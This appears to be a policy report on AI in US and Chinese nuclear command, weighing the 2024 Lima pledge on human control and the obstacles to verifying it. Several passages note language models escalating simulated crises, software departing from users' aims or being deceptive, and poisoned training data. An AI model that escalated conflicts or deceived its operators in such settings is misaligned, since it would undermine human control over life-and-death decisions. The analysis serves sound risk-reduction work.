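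The American analyst Bruce Blair reconstructed how the system worked in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), using interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In his account, the military's general staff would first send a message to a special radio station. The message contained part of the codes that normally prevent lower ranks from launching, and it allowed the station to act without further orders. Electronic devices there then checked for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If they registered both, the equipment formed a launch order and sent it to rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. These would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting an order that fired the nuclear missiles without any action by their local crews. In a test on 13 November 1984, one such rocket relayed the order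 to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched.

Accounts differ on how much the people in the radio station decided. Blair wrote that a small team was needed only for "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automated. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who investigated Perimeter for *Wired*, said in an interview carried by KPBS (2009) that the system passed the ability to launch to a junior official in a bunker once it had found signs of a nuclear strike and could not reach the defence ministry. Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, denies that Perimeter ever had an automatic response and regards it as a communications system for use when other links have failed.

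Podvig cites an internal Communist Party document from 1985 in which a senior official, Oleg Belyakov, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" was not getting enough attention. Belyakov probably would not have pressed for such a system if the one tested the year before had already been fully automatic. This supports the accounts in which a person makes the final decision. RAND describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, which fits either version because a bunker officer is not a national leader.

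If the crew could refuse, Perimeter satisfies the Lima sentence, because a human controls the decision, even if he is a junior officer underground with little to go on beyond a silent communications line and a signal that bombs have exploded. If the crew only performed mechanical steps, the last real human decision was the general staff's activation of the system, and Perimeter satisfies the sentence only if an advance decision is enough. A US arrangement would satisfy it more easily. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, US commanders had authority to order retaliation under similar conditions. A general would then have made the decision, and the Lima sentence doesn't require that a president make it.

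Perimeter also gives reason to doubt that more human control is always safer. One of its developers, Valery Yarynich, told Thompson (2009) that its purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake." Leaders who saw an ambiguous radar signal could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. If the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, they could switch it off. Without it, they might have felt forced to launch within minutes. Thompson thought it had made the world safer on balance. Blair was less reassured. He wrote that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis. Both could be right, since a back-up system can make one kind of mistake less likely and another more likely.

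### Warnings and advice

AI that classifies a radar track as an attack may in effect determine whether a president uses nuclear weapons. On the narrow reading of the Lima statement, it takes no part in that decision, because it only supplies information and the president decides. Su and colleagues note that Russia's nuclear doctrine, updated in November 2024, lists the receipt of data on ballistic missile launches among the conditions relevant to nuclear use. When a doctrine ties a response to a warning, the person or system that issues the warning has a large influence on the outcome.

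The 2022 wording plainly covers this work, because classifying a track informs the decision. It would still allow the software if an officer had a genuine chance to check the result. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) describes an arrangement that gave officers this chance. Officers at lower-level command centres had two sets of displays, one with data directly from some of the sensors and the other with NORAD's analysis of all the data. If the two disagreed, the officers had reason to doubt the analysis. An officer who sees only the software's result cannot check it, though approving it might count as "involvement".

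Ranking strike options is harder to judge because human staff already do it. They write the menu of options in the president's "football", and this isn't seen as taking the decision from him. But he can ask an adviser why an option comes first and expect an honest attempt at an answer, which software may not be able to give. Su and colleagues add that there have been too few nuclear crises to supply much training data, which pushes developers towards large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They cite several studies and war games in which such models contributed to escalation. Those results come from simulations and partly from older models, so they justify caution but don't predict what current software would recommend.

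Under either text, a ranked list of options is easiest to defend if it includes waiting as an option and the leader can see what the software left out. If the software removes options without showing the leader, the leader can choose only among those that remain.

### After the order

Suppose a president orders a nuclear strike on a missile base and software then redirects one of the weapons because a mobile launcher has moved. The Lima sentence allows this if "the decision to use" is complete once the president has ordered the strike. It prohibits this if a decision to use a nuclear weapon always includes the choice of target. The second reading is more natural, because a president who approved an attack on a remote base has not approved one on a launcher parked beside a city.

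The 2022 wording covers "executing" the decision, so the dispute would be over whether choosing a new target is "critical". Su and colleagues report that, in the debate on autonomous conventional weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross treats selecting and attacking targets as the critical functions over which people must keep significant control. If the same standard applied here, software could correct a missile's course but would need a person's approval to change its target.

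Uncrewed vehicles raise the same problem over a longer period. Ballistic missiles are also uncrewed, but they follow a set path and land within about half an hour. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead. Russia announced a test of it on 29 October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025). Newsday reported that Putin said the vehicle had run on its own reactor for the first time after launch from a submarine, and that its warhead was more powerful than the one on Russia's newest intercontinental missile.

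Poseidon is now close to service. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that *Khabarovsk*, a submarine built to carry the weapon, was undergoing sea trials in the White Sea in August 2026. In late October the head of a Russian naval support organisation said that the submarine would soon join the fleet, according to Sputnik's *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队* (2026). The same article reports that Putin spoke in July of working to put Poseidon on combat duty.

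These accounts describe Poseidon's reactor and warhead in more detail than its software, but human control depends on the software. If an officer orders it to attack a particular port and it only navigates there, it resembles a very slow missile. A vehicle that waited offshore and decided for itself when a war had begun would fail under both texts. A vehicle sent to attack on a human order, but which its commanders could no longer contact, is a harder case because they could not reverse their decision. The Lima sentence doesn't specify whether control has to last until the weapon explodes. The 2022 paper comes closer to requiring this, because its sponsors also promise to keep nuclear weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations.

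In October 2025, Su and colleagues wrote that no autonomous nuclear system was thought to be in operation yet, and suggested an international ban on such systems. They would extend the ban to any vehicle able to carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, so that a state could not escape it by labelling its drone conventional. In 2023, members of Congress proposed a narrower US bill that would have denied federal funds for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. Either measure would settle more questions about uncrewed vehicles than the Lima sentence does.

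### An attack on the other side's control

In the last case, AI largely runs one country's conventional or cyber attack on the radars, satellites or communications links that the other's leaders depend on. On the usual reading, both texts allow this, because each government is speaking about its own nuclear weapons. The phrase "sovereign decisions" in the 2022 paper supports this reading.

The Lima sentence contains no such phrase. If Biden and Xi affirmed a general need for human control, an attack that cut Chinese leaders off from their missile brigades, or left an American president with no warning data, would work against what they affirmed. A diplomat could argue this, but military planners in both governments probably don't accept it. Disabling an enemy's command network is an established aim in war, and one sentence in a summit readout gives planners little reason to abandon it.

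Recent conflicts show why the omission matters. In May 2025 India struck Pakistan with cruise missiles that used AI for guidance and target recognition. One strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. They also report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones have damaged Russian early-warning radars. In both cases people could have remained in charge of every nuclear weapon while a conventional attack reduced the time or information available to them.

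### A narrow commitment, and how far it holds

The Lima sentence is a narrow AI commitment because it rules out only machine control, at one point in a system. Most other rules for AI require somebody to judge how reliable the software is and whether its goals match those of its users, which is difficult even for the companies that build the most advanced models. A rule about who makes the decision avoids this problem because it excludes every program, whether trustworthy or deceptive. It also doesn't go out of date when a better model appears.

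That advantage applies only to the act of deciding. Suppose a president has six minutes left to decide, and software puts the probability of an attack at 97 percent, offers three responses and recommends one. He has no other information and approves the recommendation. A human has formally made the decision, but whether he controlled it depends on how the software arrived at 97 percent, why it offered those three responses and whether he had any basis for rejecting them. Judging that requires examining the software's reliability and aims, which the narrow rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

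This can happen even if the software is not hostile. Su and colleagues describe automation bias, in which people gradually stop questioning a machine's output and mistake its suggestions for their own judgement. They also warn that an adversary could corrupt a system's training data. In that case the president would still give the order, but the adversary would have influenced it.

One remedy is to keep the rule narrow but apply it at more points, for example by requiring a person who can see the original sensor data to confirm any warning. This would still limit what the software may do without requiring anyone to determine its goals. The 2022 wording is a partial step toward this. The drawback is that each added point needs its own definition and, eventually, its own method of verification.

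### Whether the pledge misses the main risks

Three weeks after the Lima meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that the pledge addresses the wrong danger, because preventing AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. They were more concerned about software that invents false information, reasons in ways nobody can follow, is open to cyberattack or departs from its users' aims. Such errors can spread through a command system while people remain formally in charge. Operators may trust the software too much, or distrust it so completely that they hesitate when they need to act. Saltini and Pan concluded that promises to keep humans in the loop offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without a limit on the overall risk.

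Saltini and Pan suggest a numerical limit on the risk of an accidental launch, for example below 1 in 10 million per year. This follows the regulation of civil nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a benchmark that a reactor accident should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. Under this approach, the regulator sets the required result and leaves the method to the designer. In the commission's example, a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, but the designer can choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

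Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, a diagram that starts from one failure and follows each way it could be caught or missed. Some invented figures show the method. Suppose software produces false evidence of an attack once in ten years. Back-up systems miss the error 1 time in 1,000, officers then miss it 1 time in 100, and a leader who receives the false warning orders a launch 1 time in 10. Multiplying these gives

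0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0000001,

or 1 in 10 million per year. Now suppose that the officers see only the software's own summary and miss the error half the time. The risk rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 200,000, with the same number of people in the loop. This is the strongest support for Saltini and Pan's argument, because a pledge that only requires a human to be present cannot distinguish between the two arrangements.

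The same example shows the weakness of their alternative, because every figure in it is a guess and nobody can test the total against experience. Even if the yearly risk were 1 in 100, the chance of 80 years without an accidental launch would be about 45 percent, so a clean record is almost no evidence that the risk is as low as 1 in 10 million. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods handle human and organisational failings poorly and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile because it would show how little a bare promise of human control guarantees. They also point out that there is no simple way to verify such a promise, but a rival's estimate of its own accident risk would be at least as hard to verify.

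Another gap in a numerical limit on accidents is that, on its own, it would permit a fully automatic launch system if the calculated risk of error were low enough. The Lima sentence rules out that system however reliable its builders believe it to be. This is the argument for treating the pledge as a minimum that excludes the most extreme arrangement while governments argue about the rest. WUTC (2024) reported that Sullivan called it an important first step, and the Arms Control Association describes commitments of this kind as "meaningful first steps" that leave other risks open. The minimum is also easier to accept now, because neither government has said that it wants a machine to make the decision. Agreement would be harder if one of them had already built such a system and come to depend on it.

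Su and colleagues report that some officials from states without nuclear weapons object even to this minimum. In closed meetings, these officials have worried that stressing human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The Lima sentence neither endorses nor condemns nuclear use, and a president who mistakenly decided to launch after careful thought would have complied with it. Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to build on the pledge with measurable safety goals, which is compatible with treating it as a minimum. Their warning applies to governments that treat human control as proof that the other risks are also under control.

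## Where AI already enters US and Chinese nuclear command

Neither the United States nor China has published an inventory of the AI in its nuclear command system, so anyone judging compliance with the Lima statement has to piece one together from testimony, programme descriptions, purchasing records and technical papers. None of this shows software deciding on a launch in either country. AI is used mostly in supporting roles, in intelligence analysis, maintenance and weapons research, though American officials want to use it more directly in nuclear command.

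The evidence is uneven. A contract or published experiment shows that work took place, but not that the result entered service. An official statement of intent shows a plan. Much of the rest is inference by analysts, who reason that a missile may contain AI because it would benefit from it.

The fullest survey is a SIPRI study, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), which draws on official documents and on technical, media and industry reports, many of them in Chinese. Its summary makes stronger claims about China than the body does. In the summary, Saalman lists what AI does for Chinese forces and writes that China "has integrated" functions such as precision guidance in the DF-26 missile. In the body, she writes only that AI "has the potential" to improve guidance and that the DF-26 would benefit from it. Someone who read only the summary would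 believe that China has fielded systems for which she offers no direct evidence.

### The American rebuilding of NC3

The United States built many parts of its NC3 system with analogue technology and is only now replacing them with digital equipment. Machine-learning software needs digital data and computers that can exchange it, so the replacement makes AI possible where it could not run before. It also removes an accidental protection, because Hays notes that the old equipment is less exposed to some modern cyberattacks. Hays adds that the risk grows where new digital parts connect to the old equipment.

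Several large programmes are under way, including FORGE, a new ground system for the next generation of infrared warning satellites, which is meant to combine their data better. The Space Force announced a contract award for it in May 2025. Another programme will replace the ageing aircraft from which the president could command in a nuclear war, under a $13 billion contract from 2024. Hays does not describe these as AI programmes, but they will produce and carry the data that AI would use.

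Strategic Command has said more about its aims for AI than about the systems it uses. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told a conference in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." In testimony to the Senate in March 2025, he said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and repeated the 2022 promise of a human in the loop. He also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture". This is the clearest official sign that the command wants AI inside the nuclear system, and the word "gap" suggests that adoption was incomplete.

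His deputy and nominated successor, Vice Admiral Richard Correll, was less specific in October 2025. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he called the NC3 system "assured, reliable, resilient, and credible" and said modernisation would keep it so. He did not mention AI in that answer.

Outside experts disagree about how to read the official position. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. His background gives his view weight, but it is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, part of which he quotes in the same article. Hays says, more carefully, that Strategic Command is exploring AI but the United States has made no explicit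 policy decision to use it at the critical decision points.

The Pentagon does not seem to treat nuclear uses of AI as urgent. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, reported in June that these uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They named one nuclear project that was still progressing, which was using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack.

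### Detecting and assessing an attack

American warning satellites have automatically recognised the heat of missile engines since the 1970s. In newer work using machine learning, the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings, and the Space Force has explored AI that would help tell missiles from debris or reflected sunlight. Hays presents both efforts as exploratory, so they don't show that the United States has changed how it confirms an attack.

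There is less official evidence for China. Its November 2025 arms control white paper lists "strategic early warning" among the capabilities the country is building, but Saalman quotes nothing in it that links early warning to AI. Her description of the sensors comes from a 2024 report by Wood, Stone and Corbett for a US Air Force institute. It describes long-range radars, warning satellites and radars that detect low-flying cruise missiles, whose data would go to joint command posts. Saalman infers that AI "would ostensibly" help the missile force sift this data.

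Two reports come closer to showing AI in China's warning network, though neither shows that the software is part of it. *China Youth Daily* reported in 2018 that the state missile maker CASIC had begun working in 2015 on recognising targets with deep learning and on combining data from several radars. In 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at the Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy had developed AI to predict the path of hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on their way to a target. The second report is stronger evidence because the researchers belong to a military academy devoted to early warning.

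In November 2020 the Strategic Support Force, then China's space and cyber service, reportedly ordered an AI-based "early warning platform" from a company called EverSec. The platform warns of cyber threats, not missiles, so it is less relevant to nuclear command than its name suggests.

Chinese imaging satellites also use AI, reportedly identifying small objects with 95 percent precision in one case and tracking the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in another. They could show Chinese leaders where US forces are, but they would not detect a missile launch. Saalman dates the carrier tracking to May 2022, although the article cited for it was published that April.

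### Advising the people who decide

The best-documented American uses of AI for decision support are outside the nuclear system. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses AI to find objects in surveillance images. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced four trials of advanced AI across 15 kinds of task, including command and control and decision support. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon has since used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran. A separate effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces is meant for conventional war, though Hays considers its tools directly relevant to NC3.

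Generative AI could affect a nuclear decision without anyone installing it in NC3, and Shanahan thinks this is almost certain to happen. An intelligence analyst might ask a language model to summarise reports about Chinese missile launchers. The summary could then go into an assessment that reaches the officers who prepare nuclear options, with nothing to show that a model wrote part of it. Shanahan therefore wants US leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to work behind nuclear options. Without such a rule, a president could sincerely but wrongly declare that no AI had influenced his decision.

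The Chinese army has shown a similar interest in AI. It awarded a contract to 4Paradigm, which advertises a machine-learning platform for modelling and decision-making. Another supplier, DataExa, has built an AI wargame called AlphaWar. A team at a military university reportedly runs simulations whose results "assist human decision-making", and Strategic Support Force researchers connected an experimental military AI to two commercial chatbots to teach it about unpredictable human opponents. The armed forces also use the Chinese model DeepSeek, but reportedly for non-combat support.

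Several of the contracts come from Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study of Chinese military purchasing. They are good evidence that units wanted these products in 2020 but weak evidence about nuclear command in 2026, because the ground forces do not operate China's nuclear missiles and none of the purchases was for a nuclear unit, as Saalman describes them.

Chinese journals can mislead readers in a different way. Saalman finds that Chinese academics write a good deal about American systems and draw heavily on Western analysis. A Chinese paper on AI in nuclear decisions may therefore describe what Chinese experts believe the Pentagon is doing. It is evidence of what worries or interests those experts, but not of what their own government has built.

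### Sending the order and delivering the weapon

The closest the United States comes to using AI after a decision is the cybersecurity work that Scharre and Depp mention. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is also developing software that would defend military networks by itself. According to Saalman, the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists potential for AI in the low-frequency receivers and aircrew terminals that take in orders, and in the system for the president's conference calls. This listing does not mean that the uses are funded, but the conference system still deserves attention because software there would be running while the president was deciding.

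Most of the evidence about AI in the weapons themselves concerns maintenance. Drones collect data on the surface of B-52 bombers to speed up maintenance, and in 2023 the Air Force announced plans to fit the bombers with pods carrying AI-driven sensors. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in the Trident submarine missile, and says the Minuteman missile's guidance does not learn or adapt.

AI has flown an experimental combat drone in formation with an F-15E, a fighter that can carry conventional or nuclear bombs. The test was not nuclear, but Saalman sees a possible route to future nuclear missions. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it reserves the term "human control" for nuclear weapons. The rules for a drone flying beside an F-15E could therefore depend on which type of bomb the fighter is carrying.

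In China, a launch order would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, according to Wood, Stone and Corbett. Saalman reports no AI in that link. Her claims about delivery systems are nearly all inferences. She considers gliders likely candidates for AI steering, and writes that the H-6N bomber "may" have automated decision aids and that the CJ-10 cruise missile "potentially" uses AI for targeting. She found no mention of the submarine missiles in the Chinese discussions of AI she surveyed.

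The strongest evidence that both countries use AI in nuclear weapons work comes from the laboratories that design the weapons, whose work is the furthest from a launch decision. The China Academy of Engineering Physics has published research that uses deep learning to simulate clouds of debris from high-speed collisions. In the United States, the nuclear security agency has a strategy for using AI to design, build and inspect warheads, and OpenAI announced in January 2025 that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models.

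### Why both countries feel pressure to automate

The most obvious pressure to use AI comes from faster and less predictable weapons, which leave less time to respond. In August 2021 China tested a glider that travelled through low orbit before heading for its target. Such a weapon need not follow the polar routes that the oldest American radars cover. If China is moving towards launching before enemy missiles land, as the Pentagon believes, its officers will also value software that saves them time.

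More sensors also produce more data than people can read. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems and that many ordinary military networks feed into the nuclear ones. Hiring more analysts would not help much in a crisis that lasts half an hour.

States also fear that a first strike would kill their leaders or cut their links to the forces. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in response, while the United States has relied more on people since the 1960s. If the command centres on the ground fail, an admiral or general with a staff of about 20 can direct nuclear operations from an aircraft that can send launch commands to missile silos. China also has command posts underground, on road vehicles and in aircraft. A state that fears such a strike therefore has alternatives to automation, but it must be willing to let someone below the top leader act. That may be harder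 for China, whose leaders have prioritised strict central control.

Each side also worries that the other's AI will find its hidden weapons. In a 2018 report from Tsinghua University, Chen and Zhu argued that if AI merely cast doubt on China's ability to retaliate, for example by helping the United States track mobile launchers, leaders might feel pressure to strike first. An arms race could also push states into deploying unsafe AI. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, raised the same concern about US submarines. As a safeguard, it suggested adding missiles on road vehicles, the kind of launcher Chen and Zhu had worried AI would expose.

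Other considerations weigh against automation. Lu, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance, also worried in 2025 that people would doubt an opaque system in an emergency. Language models have tended to escalate simulated crises, and one reason Saalman cites is that their training data contains more writing about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. Shanahan argues that merely believing a rival was automating could be destabilising, which gives each government a reason to make its own restraint visible to the other.

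### Whether AI could give leaders more time

Some experts expect AI to relieve the time pressure. Chen and Zhu thought better reconnaissance could give mistrustful governments more credible information about each other. Zhang, at Dalian Maritime University, argued in 2022 that more reliable early warning would reduce misjudgement. If software recognised a false alarm in one minute instead of five, officers could stop the process before it reached the president.

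Software helps only up to a point in a real attack, as some invented round figures show. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, detection and assessment take 8, and sending the order and launching take 12. The leader has 10 minutes to decide. Software that halves the time for detection and assessment raises this to 14. But if the missile arrives in 15 minutes, there is no time to decide, because the other steps take 20 minutes, or 16 with the software. Against such an attack, a leader gains more from forces that can survive it and be used later. Chen and Zhu made a related point, giving stronger missile silos as an example of how a country could offset the instability that AI causes.

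The leader also has to be able to use the minutes saved. Hays warns that speeding up the process through automation can bypass the sensors needed to confirm a first warning, and compares the danger to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He would put resilience ahead of speed and give leaders a choice of scenarios, including diplomatic ones, instead of a yes-or-no prompt.

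Cotton's phrase "enable and accelerate human decision-making" could mean faster assessment, which would give the president longer to think, or faster decisions, which would leave less time. The claim that AI gives the president more time is plausible for assessment software, provided that two independent sensors still have to agree. It is much weaker for software that recommends a response, because a ready answer encourages quick approval.

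### Which uses fit the Lima statement

The table sorts the reported uses of AI by whether they are compatible with human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The last row gives a hypothetical use that would clearly be incompatible.

| Use | Evidence | Under the Lima statement |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research in laboratories | Documented in both countries | Clearly inside |
| Bomber maintenance | Documented in the US | Clearly inside |
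| Wargames and training | Documented in China | Clearly inside |
| Protecting NC3 from cyberattack | Reported as under way in the US | Inside, unless it can cut off a person who decides |
| Sorting missile warnings | Research in both countries | Cannot be placed |
| Decision support in nuclear command | Planned in the US; inferred for China | Cannot be placed |
| Language-model text in nuclear assessments | Expected by Shanahan | Cannot be placed |
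| AI steering of nuclear missiles | Inferred for China | Inside for course corrections; cannot be placed if it changes the target |
| Software that orders a launch | Not reported in either country | Clearly outside |

The condition on cybersecurity comes from a risk that Hays describes. Software that reroutes communications under attack might accidentally leave out a key decision-maker, leaving authority with whoever was still connected. No one would have chosen to give up human control, and the system might record the rerouting as a success.

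It is unclear whether AI used for warning and decision support is consistent with the 2024 statement, because facts about the software are missing and the scope of "the decision" is unsettled. Strategic Command's stated aim falls in this group. The United States could do everything Cotton described, and China could copy it, without either government being able to show that the other had violated the statement.

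## Why the statement has no verification provisions

Biden and Xi gave their governments no way to check each other's nuclear command systems. The reason could be the kind of document they used, the poor state of US–China arms control in 2024, or the nature of the software. All three probably contributed. A longer text would fix the first problem and new talks would ease the second, but neither would be enough if the main obstacle is that command software is easy to hide and dangerous to reveal.

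### A readout at the end of a presidency

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the leaders' agreement on human control "will be reflected in the readout", according to the White House transcript. He did not mention any negotiations on a longer text. Inspection rules take a long time to write and are poorly suited to a summary of a 90-minute conversation.

Negotiating a treaty with verification provisions can take years, and Biden had nine weeks left in office when he met Xi. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in two rounds, from 1980 to 1983 and from 1985 to 1987. The treaty eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) reports that the two sides were still arguing about verification in the last stages, after they had settled what the treaty would limit.

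In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home, including a leadership transition, can help produce arms control. Governments that had relied on informal understandings may hedge by turning them into agreements with light monitoring. The Lima statement came during a US leadership transition, but it has no monitoring provisions.

The 2026 agreements are better evidence that form was not the main obstacle to verification. Trump and Xi announced their AI dialogue and incident channel in September, when Trump had more than two years left in office, and Bessent described a military agreement in November. None of these has any published means of verification. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in November also did not lay out steps for managing nuclear risks.

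The statement's form explains why one sentence published in November 2024 had no inspection clause, but not why the two governments have added nothing since. The other obstacles may even have led them to choose this form, because governments that expect to refuse inspections have little reason to negotiate a document that would require them.

### Suspended talks and the value of secrecy

When Biden and Xi met in Lima, their governments had last held arms control talks a year earlier, on 6 November 2023. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, announced that China would "hold off" on another round (Liang, 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). He blamed American arms sales to Taiwan and said that China would keep in contact on arms control only if the United States respected its "core interests". Between December 2023 and June 2024, the United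 States had approved four arms packages for Taiwan worth just over $1 billion in total. The State Department replied that linking the two issues "undermines strategic stability".

Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended the talks. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) points to Lin Jian's fuller explanation and to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks.

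The suspension removed the obvious forum in which specialists could have defined "human control" or discussed how to check it. China still joined the Lima statement four months later, affirming a principle while refusing the kind of technical talks that verification requires. The Arms Control Association lists no arms control meeting between the two countries since 2023, although officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

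China's reluctance also has a military reason that predates the latest dispute over Taiwan. Beijing has long regarded secrecy as protection for its arsenal, which is much smaller than the American one and so would be put at greater risk by disclosure. If US planners knew where every Chinese warhead and launcher was, they might hope to destroy nearly all of them in a first strike, but if they were unsure about even a few dozen, they would have to expect retaliation.

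China has traditionally required the United States and Russia to make deep cuts before it joins them in arms control. Xi did not repeat this condition in his published statement at Shenzhen in November 2026. But China may still be setting it in private, since Trump told Fox News the same morning that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons.

These views would lead China to resist almost any inspections. They are weaker evidence about what happened in Lima, because Sullivan did not say that the United States proposed inspections there and China refused.

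Distrust in Washington is another obstacle. In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, argued that China favours arms control for AI partly because "Beijing intends to cheat". Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the technical question of how to prove compliance matters, and concludes that they are not.

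Distrust alone cannot explain the lack of verification provisions, because verification is meant for governments that distrust each other. If inspectors could reliably catch cheating, an American sceptic would not need to trust China's intentions. A complete explanation also has to cover why governments refuse such inspections.

### Coe and Vaynman's condition

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so rarely agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and limits could often leave both sides better off. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can show that it is complying by allowing inspections. They argue that the difficulty is that inspections can also expose military vulnerabilities. An inspection of a military base might confirm that it holds no banned weapons but also reveal how to attack it.

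An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating (transparency), but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal (security). In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon and the other monitors it. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, the transparency requirement is

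[q + d(1 − q)] × S ≥ q × G − k.

Here q is the probability that the secret project succeeds in a given period, and d is the probability that monitoring detects a project that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off the cheater is after succeeding than after being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. S is the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. The cheater loses the reward by succeeding as well as by being caught, because the model assumes that everyone learns of a completed weapon.

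As an invented example, let q be 0.2, S 10 points, G 40 and k 2. The temptation is then 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 6, and the expected loss is 2 + 8d. The two are equal when d is 0.5, so monitoring must detect at least half of all attempts.

The security requirement sets an upper limit. Suppose a war or arms race would be worth 40 points to the inspecting state if it learned nothing from inspections, and the deal can give it at most 43. If inspections good enough to catch every violation would add 4 points to its prospects in a conflict, then

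40 + 4d ≤ 43, so d can be at most 0.75.

Any detection rate between 0.5 and 0.75 would satisfy both sides. If full access instead added 10 points, because the inspectors would see more that was useful in war, the inspected state's limit would fall to 0.3. The inspecting state would still need 0.5, so no level of access would be acceptable to both, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

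The history that Coe and Vaynman examine fits this pattern well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not limit armies or air forces, because that would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and the Admiralty did not want other countries to find out.

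In the first round of the INF talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides reached agreement in the second round, after the United States proposed access to only one production facility and a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. This is encouraging because the negotiators made inspections less dangerous by redesigning them. However, they could measure a physical object as it left a factory, whereas the 2024 statement concerns human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

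### Why command systems are an extreme case

Nuclear command systems do badly on both requirements. Two command centres could have the same antennas, consoles and staff, but one sends a launch order only after an officer confirms it, while the other sends the order when a timer runs out unless the officer objects. The difference might be a single software setting. National technical means (a state's own satellites, interception and other remote intelligence) would probably show the same buildings and much the same routine traffic at both.

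A government could also change that setting after the inspectors left, much faster than it could build a warship. Coe and Vaynman similarly expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than equally powerful warships, because only the warships are large and look different from their civilian counterparts.

The model may understate the problem. It assumes that a successful violation becomes public, because a newly armed state wants its rival to know. But a government that had promised human control would have reason to keep an automated launch system secret even after it worked. If only monitoring could reveal the system, the expected loss in the example would be 10d, and the required detection rate would rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

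Inspecting a command system is even more dangerous than inspecting a missile factory, where the secrets are mostly things that happen to be near the banned item. The command system is itself among the most valuable secrets a state has. To confirm that a person must approve a launch, an inspector might have to learn which sensors count as confirmation of an attack, who takes over if the leader dies and which communications links would survive, all of which would help an enemy plan a first strike.

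Of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Iraq in the 1990s is the closest to the problem of inspecting a nuclear command centre. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors needed access to both, but that access could also have helped the United States overthrow him, which it was trying to do. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. If China or the United States refused to open a command centre, it would be just as hard to tell whether it was hiding a violation or protecting its security.

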